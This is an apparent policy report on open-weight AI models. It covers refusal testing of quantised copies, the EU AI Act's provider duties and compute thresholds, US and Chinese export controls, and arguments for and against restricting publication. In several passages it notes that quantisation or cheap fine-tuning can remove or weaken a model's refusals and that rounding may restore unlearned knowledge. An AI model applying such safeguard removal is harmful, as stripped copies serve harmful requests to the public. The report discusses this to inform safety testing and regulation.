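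Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, promised in December 2024 to test their models for dangerous behaviour and be more open about safety, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). DeepSeek's new policy is more specific. The company says the model card for each new general-purpose release will list the risks DeepSeek evaluated, summarise the results, including those from outside evaluators, and give the company's reasons for publishing. The level of detail in these summaries won't be clear until its next large release.

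### Quantised copies and copies made by others

Of the developers compared earlier, only OpenAI published refusal and jailbreak results that clearly applied to the downloadable checkpoint. 程's account of DeepSeek's policy mentions tests without external filters, but no separate tests of quantised copies. DeepSeek publishes its models in low precision, so testing the released files would cover that format, but not the smaller versions that other people make from them.

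A worst-case test for deliberate misuse at the highest available precision should cover most quantised copies, because the tester has already removed the model's refusals and further rounding usually makes it less capable. An exception is a model from which the developer tried to remove dangerous knowledge through unlearning, because rounding may bring that knowledge back. Smaller copies also let more people run the model, so a developer estimating total risk has to consider how many people could use it as well as how dangerous it could become.

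For ordinary users, however, a worst-case test is no substitute for refusal results, which few developers publish even for their own quantised checkpoints.

Developers have little power over copies made by others. A licence can forbid certain uses or require people to label their changes, but it won't stop someone who ignores it. DeepSeek says its licence and terms of use cover the harms in its policy, yet it releases most of its weights under the MIT licence, which doesn't restrict harmful uses. After a release, the company plans to follow public reports and research about its models and to accept reports of problems. This could help it improve the next model, but it won't change the copies already in use. A developer can reduce the demand for untested conversions by publishing quantised versions itself, along with the results of refusal tests on each.

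### The case for publishing weights

Keeping a model closed also has drawbacks. People who can run a model on their own machines don't have to send private data to its developer, so a hospital could use it on patient records without those records leaving the building. Security teams can search their own systems for weaknesses without sharing the details with an outside company. Özcan and colleagues want stricter conditions for release but accept that open weights give start-ups, teachers and governments access to tools they might otherwise not have.

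Open weights also make customers less dependent on one supplier. If DeepSeek raises its prices, changes a model or withdraws it, a customer with a downloaded copy can keep using it or pay another company to host it. Inc. Russia warns that corporate customers could become more dependent on DeepSeek's cloud service if the company kept its strongest models closed. Political support also matters. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models*, quotes a July 2026 speech in which Xi Jinping called for encouraging "open source and openness".

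Independent safety research is another strong reason to publish weights. Kaya had to edit the weights to test whether the pattern of rounding errors affects refusals. Wei and colleagues retrained Evo 2 and showed that its data filter was weak, which its developers might otherwise have learned only after someone misused the model. Outsiders can't normally do either experiment through a hosted service. Such findings can also help the developers of closed models, who use many of the same training and quantisation methods.

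It is harder to establish how much harm open weights have caused so far. In December 2025, Transformer reported that there were few known concrete cases of people misusing DeepSeek's models to cause serious harm, and described V3.2 as probably not capable enough to be dangerous. CrowdStrike later reported attacks by hackers who used these models, but the attacks don't show how much the models helped or whether the hackers would have done almost as well with a different tool.

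Özcan and colleagues suggest releasing the weights of the most capable models only to verified users, for approved purposes. This would let some researchers study a model without making it available to everyone. However, a single leak would have the same effect as a public release, and the developer would have to decide who qualifies. Withholding only the strongest models is simpler, and many private uses would remain possible because a smaller model is often good enough. Safety researchers would lose more than private users, because they could no longer examine the weights of the riskiest models.

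## What the law asks of publishers and modifiers

People who quantise, fine-tune or host someone else's published weights rarely take on the developer's legal duties. In the EU, those duties normally stay with the company that first published the model, and pass to a modifier only after retraining on a scale almost nobody attempts. California's law on advanced AI covers only companies that do very large training runs themselves. China's proposed export controls on its largest models concern the transfer of technology abroad, not how copies behave. So someone who uploads a 4-bit copy that refuses fewer harmful requests than the original would usually have no duty under these rules to test it or report the change.

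### Provider duties in the EU

The EU's AI Act has special rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission intends to apply them. The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. As a rule of thumb, a language model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations, and large MoE models take far more than that.

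Most of the duties fall on the provider, the person or company that develops a model, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name. This includes free releases. When Alibaba uploads weights to Hugging Face, the provider is Alibaba, not Hugging Face. A provider must:

- keep technical documentation, including test results, for the authorities;
- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits;
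- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a summary of the training data;
- appoint a representative in the EU if it is based elsewhere.

Stricter rules apply to models with systemic risk, whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Under the Act, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to qualify, and the European Commission can also designate models below that threshold. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, providers must notify it within two weeks, test their models against adversarial prompts, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft.

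Training takes roughly six operations per active weight per token. DeepSeek-V3 has 37 billion active weights and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its training took 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the systemic-risk threshold. A model with 42 billion active weights, like Muse Spark Open, would reach the threshold after about 40 trillion tokens, and a dense model with 816 billion weights would reach it after 2 trillion. An MoE model can therefore be trained on far more tokens than a dense model of the same total size before it reaches the threshold. Training in FP8 doesn't change the total, because every operation counts equally under the guidelines, whatever its precision.

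### The open-source exemption

Providers of open-source models don't have to keep documentation for the authorities, supply it to companies that build on the model, or appoint an EU representative. They still need a copyright policy and a summary of the training data. To qualify for these exemptions, a provider must publish the weights, the architecture and instructions for use, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute the model without paying.

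The guidelines list terms that disqualify a licence, such as requiring an additional licence above a certain number of users or a separate commercial licence for particular uses. MIT and Apache 2.0 contain no such terms. The licences of Muse Spark Open, Kimi K3 and Mistral Large 4 probably do not qualify, because each requires some companies to make a separate agreement before selling access.

Models with systemic risk lose the exemption whatever their licence, so the largest open-weight models are the least likely to benefit from it. The March 2025 version of DeepSeek-V3, the first with its weights under the MIT licence, could qualify because its training compute is probably below the threshold, but a successor trained with four times as much compute would not.

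### When a modifier becomes the provider

A developer that quantises its own model remains responsible for the result. The guidelines treat all of the developer's later work on a model, explicitly including quantisation, as part of the same model's lifecycle. Alibaba therefore has the same duties for its FP8 copy as for the BF16 original.

Someone other than the original provider who modifies a model becomes a provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator is whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. If the modifier cannot determine or estimate the original compute, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary of the Commission's guidelines, stresses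 that this threshold never applies to the original provider.

Quantisation by an outsider is nowhere near the limit. Suppose someone calibrates a 4-bit copy of a model with 42 billion active weights on 512 samples of 2,048 tokens each:

1. The samples contain 512 × 2,048 ≈ 1.05 million tokens.
2. Running the model takes about two operations per active weight per token, or 84 billion operations per token.
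3. The total is 84 billion × 1.05 million ≈ 8.8 × 10¹⁶ operations.
4. A third of 10²⁵ is 3.3 × 10²⁴, about 38 million times as many.

Even the lower limit, a third of 10²³, is about 380,000 times the total. Some methods process the samples several times, but even a thousand passes would fall short of either limit. Uncalibrated conversions, like mbehr90's FP8 copy of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, use no sample text.

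Ordinary fine-tuning is also far below the limit. Training takes about three times as much computation per token as running the model, so a user would have to train this model on 13 trillion tokens to reach a third of 10²⁵ operations. Training on five million tokens of new examples, a generous amount for changing how a model responds to harmful requests, would take about 1.3 × 10¹⁸ operations, less than a millionth of the limit.

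| Action | Who has the provider's duties in the EU |
|---|---|
| A developer publishes its own FP8 copy | The developer |
| A user uploads a 4-bit conversion | The original developer, for the original model; normally nobody for the conversion |
| A company retrains the model with more than a third of the original compute | That company, for its modification |
| A company hosts the unchanged weights | The original developer |
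| A company builds the model into a product for the EU, although the developer clearly excluded the EU market | The company selling the product |

The last case does not require modifying the model. If a developer's terms clearly exclude distribution and use in the EU, a company that puts the model into a product there may take on duties it cannot easily meet, such as summarising training data it has never seen.

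A modifier who exceeds the limit must document only the modification, including any new training data. But if the original model had systemic risk, the modified one does too, and the modifier must notify the Commission and carry out the risk assessments.

The rules have applied since 2 August 2025, but providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. Clifford Chance's *GPAI Guidelines Insights* (2025) suggests that a developer could keep this extra time even if it changes its old model, while an outsider who significantly changes the same model could not. DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3 in 2024, so it could argue that it has until August 2027 to bring a new 4-bit copy into compliance.

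### Does a limit on compute catch changes in behaviour?

A limit set at a third of the original training compute misses most of the changes described in earlier sections, because they need far less. Kadadekar's GPTQ quantisation of Llama 3.2 1B cut its refusal rate by 68 percentage points, and Nvidia's fine-tuning greatly changed how gpt-oss-20b handled harmless requests that sound dangerous. Removing a model's refusals entirely also takes little compute.

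The underlying legal test is broader than the compute limit. CMS's *General-purpose AI models*, another law firm's guide, describes significant change as the core test and the one-third figure as only an indicator. Removing a very capable model's refusals might meet that test, because it could significantly change the systemic risk. The Commission's FAQ, however, says modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically when" they use more than a third of the compute, so enforcement against someone far below the limit seems unlikely. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these rules, has since published further answers. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, these tie a modifier's duties to the level of modification and to who controls the resulting system.

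The Commission's guidelines say the modifier should take over after a very large modification because the original provider could not reasonably foresee how it would change the risk. Small changes are much easier to foresee. Any developer that publishes weights knows that people will quantise them and that some will remove the refusals. By the same reasoning, the provider of a model with systemic risk should cover both in its own risk assessment.

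The EU's Code of Practice is a voluntary way for providers to show that they comply. Signatories to its safety chapter agree to describe the versions of a model they make available, including differences in systemic risk between them. They also agree to use safeguards that are robust to attacks such as fine-tuning, taking into account how they release the model. A signatory that published both a BF16 and a 4-bit version would have to consider whether their risks differ. But systemic risk means large-scale harm, so a moderate rise in harmful answers from a school's chatbot might not qualify.

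For open-weight models below the systemic-risk threshold, the developer has no duty to test for systemic risk, and whoever converts the model is not a provider. A limit based on behaviour would close this gap but would be hard to apply. Sokhansanj counted more than 8,000 repositories just for models with altered safety behaviour, and many hobbyists could not run the 16-bit original for comparison. Compute is a poor measure of behaviour, but modifiers can calculate it in advance and the authorities can check it.

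The Act's rules for finished products apply whichever checkpoint the product uses. Since 2 August 2026, users must be told when they are dealing with an AI system. Rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and education will apply from 2 December 2027, after a postponement described in The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). They include requirements for accuracy and robustness, so a company that sells recruitment software running on a 4-bit copy will be responsible for how that copy performs.

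### What the Commission can enforce

The Commission has been able to enforce the rules for model providers since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A recall would be much less effective for an open-weight model than for a hosted one, because it would not reach copies people have already downloaded.

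Enforcement has been cautious so far. According to CADE, the AI Office prefers technical discussions with companies and expects to use its formal powers when these fail. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that by late November 2026 the Commission had sent OpenAI and Anthropic questions about recent safety incidents. Uuk also describes an open letter that calls for the full range of measures, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. The letter points out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and asks the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations. Such checks would matter for quantised models too, since a developer might report tests of one format and distribute another.

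### State and federal measures in the US

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's systemic-risk threshold. They must publish a report when they release such a model or a substantially modified version of one. Developers with yearly revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027, is similar.

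SB 53 sets a compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations and counts later fine-tuning towards it. However, it defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, that much compute to train the model. A person who quantises a model trained by Meta has not done so. The threshold may also exclude many open-weight models. A model with 42 billion active weights would need about 400 trillion training tokens to reach it, 27 times as many as DeepSeek-V3 used.

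Federal action has centred on export controls. In January 2025, the Commerce Department adopted a rule restricting exports of advanced models' weights, but exempted published weights. *The Open Weight Paradox*, a LessWrong post, quotes the department's explanation that the economic and social benefits of open weights outweighed the risks at the time. The post argues that exemptions like this made the rule largely symbolic. In May 2025, the department announced that it would withdraw the rule.

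In June 2026, the department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to two of its hosted models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic switched the models off for all customers because it could not check every user's nationality in real time, according to Khawam's *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026). Another article in the legal publication Lawfare describes the order as the first US export control on an AI model rather than chips, and says the department later reversed its decision on Fable 5. The day after the order, Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.2 under an MIT licence and advertised that businesses anywhere could run it on their own hardware.

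Such an order would do little once a model's weights were public, but Khawam argues that export controls can still help if they apply at the right points. For open weights, the clearest such point is before publication.

A restriction at that point could conflict with the First Amendment's protection of free speech. In *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice*, a federal appeals panel ruled in 1999 that encryption source code was protected speech and that the export licensing rules violated the Constitution. The full court withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules before the rehearing. Supporters of open weights can argue that publishing a model is also a way for researchers to share knowledge. The argument is weaker for weights than for source code. Programmers can learn how code works by reading it, but nobody can do that with billions of weights,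 so courts might treat a file of weights more like a machine than a text.

The debate in July 2026 was about Chinese models that were already public. GZERO Media's *Open vs. closed* (2026) reported that the White House was considering adding Chinese AI developers to the Entity List, which names foreign organisations subject to export restrictions, and that this would effectively cut off US access without a licence. The list normally controls what US companies supply to the organisations on it, so it isn't obvious how it would apply to a US company that quantises a copy of Kimi K3 it has already downloaded. In August, Rogin and Frankel's *Washington is mobilizing to deal with the threat of Chinese AI* found that most US officials saw the spread of these models as a threat but did not agree on a response.

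### China's draft export controls

China's government is considering export restrictions on the same models. On 16 October 2026, it proposed adding 40 technologies to its export-control catalogue, 23 of them in AI. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) counts 14 complete bans and 26 restrictions that would require a licence.

The bans would cover core technology for models trained on the most sensitive national data, and for AI agents that serve defence, central government work or critical infrastructure, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). Ding and Anderson's article also lists tools that can attack infrastructure, government networks or military targets.

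China's planned licensing rules are more likely to cover large open-weight models than small ones. According to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), they would apply to the core technology of models that were trained on "important data" and have at least 2 trillion parameters, or that rank among the world's top ten on measures such as performance and usage. The article names Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max as examples of models above the size threshold. DeepSeek-V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, is below it but might qualify through its ranking.

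Quantisation does not reduce the number of parameters, so a quantised copy of Kimi K3 would still exceed the size limit. Deleting enough experts to remove about 30% of its weights would bring it below 2 trillion parameters. The reported terms don't make clear whether a reduced copy would count as a separate model.

China's draft controls would not cover open-source technology that is already public, so a user in Europe who converts the published weights of Kimi K3 would not need China's permission. It is less certain how the controls would apply to a Chinese developer's next release. The Straits Times reports that open-source exports could receive automatic licences. Running a covered model on servers abroad would count as an export, but EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026) says that some online services would fall outside the large-model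 controls. An open-weight release would be a transfer of technology because it gives foreigners the model files, which answering their questions through a website does not.

The proposal already has some legal effect. Since 16 October, Chinese companies have had to register before they sell or license any of the 40 technologies abroad, or transfer control of them to a foreign owner. ChinaTalk finds no precedent in earlier revisions for this temporary registration and suggests that officials want better information before they decide what to license. The News International's *China proposes tighter AI export controls amid US rivalry* reported that public consultation on the draft was due to close on 15 November. Ding and Anderson still described it as a draft that month.

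In August, two months before the proposal, Cheung and Wang (2026) predicted in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* that China would let companies freely publish models with basic abilities, require a security review for the most advanced ones, and keep the most sensitive for domestic use. The draft mostly fits this prediction, though the number of parameters is a crude measure of how dangerous a model is. DeepSeek's own release policy compares abilities in each risk area instead.

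### Should governments restrict publication?

The best argument for restrictions is that nobody can control a model once it is published. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* points out that no gatekeeper can then stop criminals from using it. If a model could substantially help people build biological weapons, even a small chance of misuse might justify keeping it closed, because the developer could never undo the release. This argument doesn't apply to most models, because criminals could easily do without their help.

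The June 2026 order to Anthropic is one of the best arguments against restrictions. Customers around the world lost access to two models over a dispute they had no part in, while anyone with downloaded weights could keep working. Astral Codex Ten argues that only an open-weight model can truly belong to its user. The industry letter of July 2026, published as Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), compares open weights to the open-source software that now supports most of the internet. More than 20 companies, including Nvidia, urged the US government not to restrict open-weight models, and warned that a ban would weaken competition and leave a few "single points of failure".

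Many participants in the debate have a commercial interest in the outcome. GZERO Media notes that Microsoft and Nvidia benefit because open models increase demand for cloud computing and chips. Anthropic sells access to closed models, but has said that it never advocated a ban and that open-weight models without dangerous capabilities are a public good. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, instead wants to restrict chip exports, prevent companies from copying models by training on their answers at scale, and require safety tests for all sufficiently powerful models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026). Required tests would probably reduce misuse more than a ban on Chinese models would, because a model's dangerous abilities don't depend on where its developer is based.

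Restrictions in one country may also achieve little. If the US stopped its developers from publishing weights, users could switch to Chinese models, which Rogin and Frankel say already process almost 60% of the text passing through OpenRouter, a popular service that gives access to many models. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* calls policies that hold back domestic open-weight developers the greatest threat to US leadership in AI. The Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* likewise says the danger to innovation and liberty is greater than the security risk, although it accepts that there may be reasons to keep Chinese models out of certain infrastructure.

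This objection would be weaker if China also restricted its strongest models. In *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, the US think tank CNAS (2026) describes the October draft as a possible shift away from China's long support for open-weight models. CNAS had earlier highlighted a Reuters report that Chinese officials met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai in July to discuss limits on foreign access, including a ban on public release. Under such a restriction, countries that rely on Chinese weights would keep their existing copies but might not receive newer models or safety improvements. This would give them a reason to support open-weight developers elsewhere, which could make an international limit harder to agree.

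Some proposals would tie the release of open weights to risk assessments instead of banning it or leaving it unrestricted. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) recommends using a rigorous risk assessment to decide how openly to release each model. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* suggests letting US companies cooperate on security without breaking competition law if they publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule. Each model would first have to pass an independent risk evaluation. Both proposals depend on good tests, which would also have to cover refusals in the formats people download.
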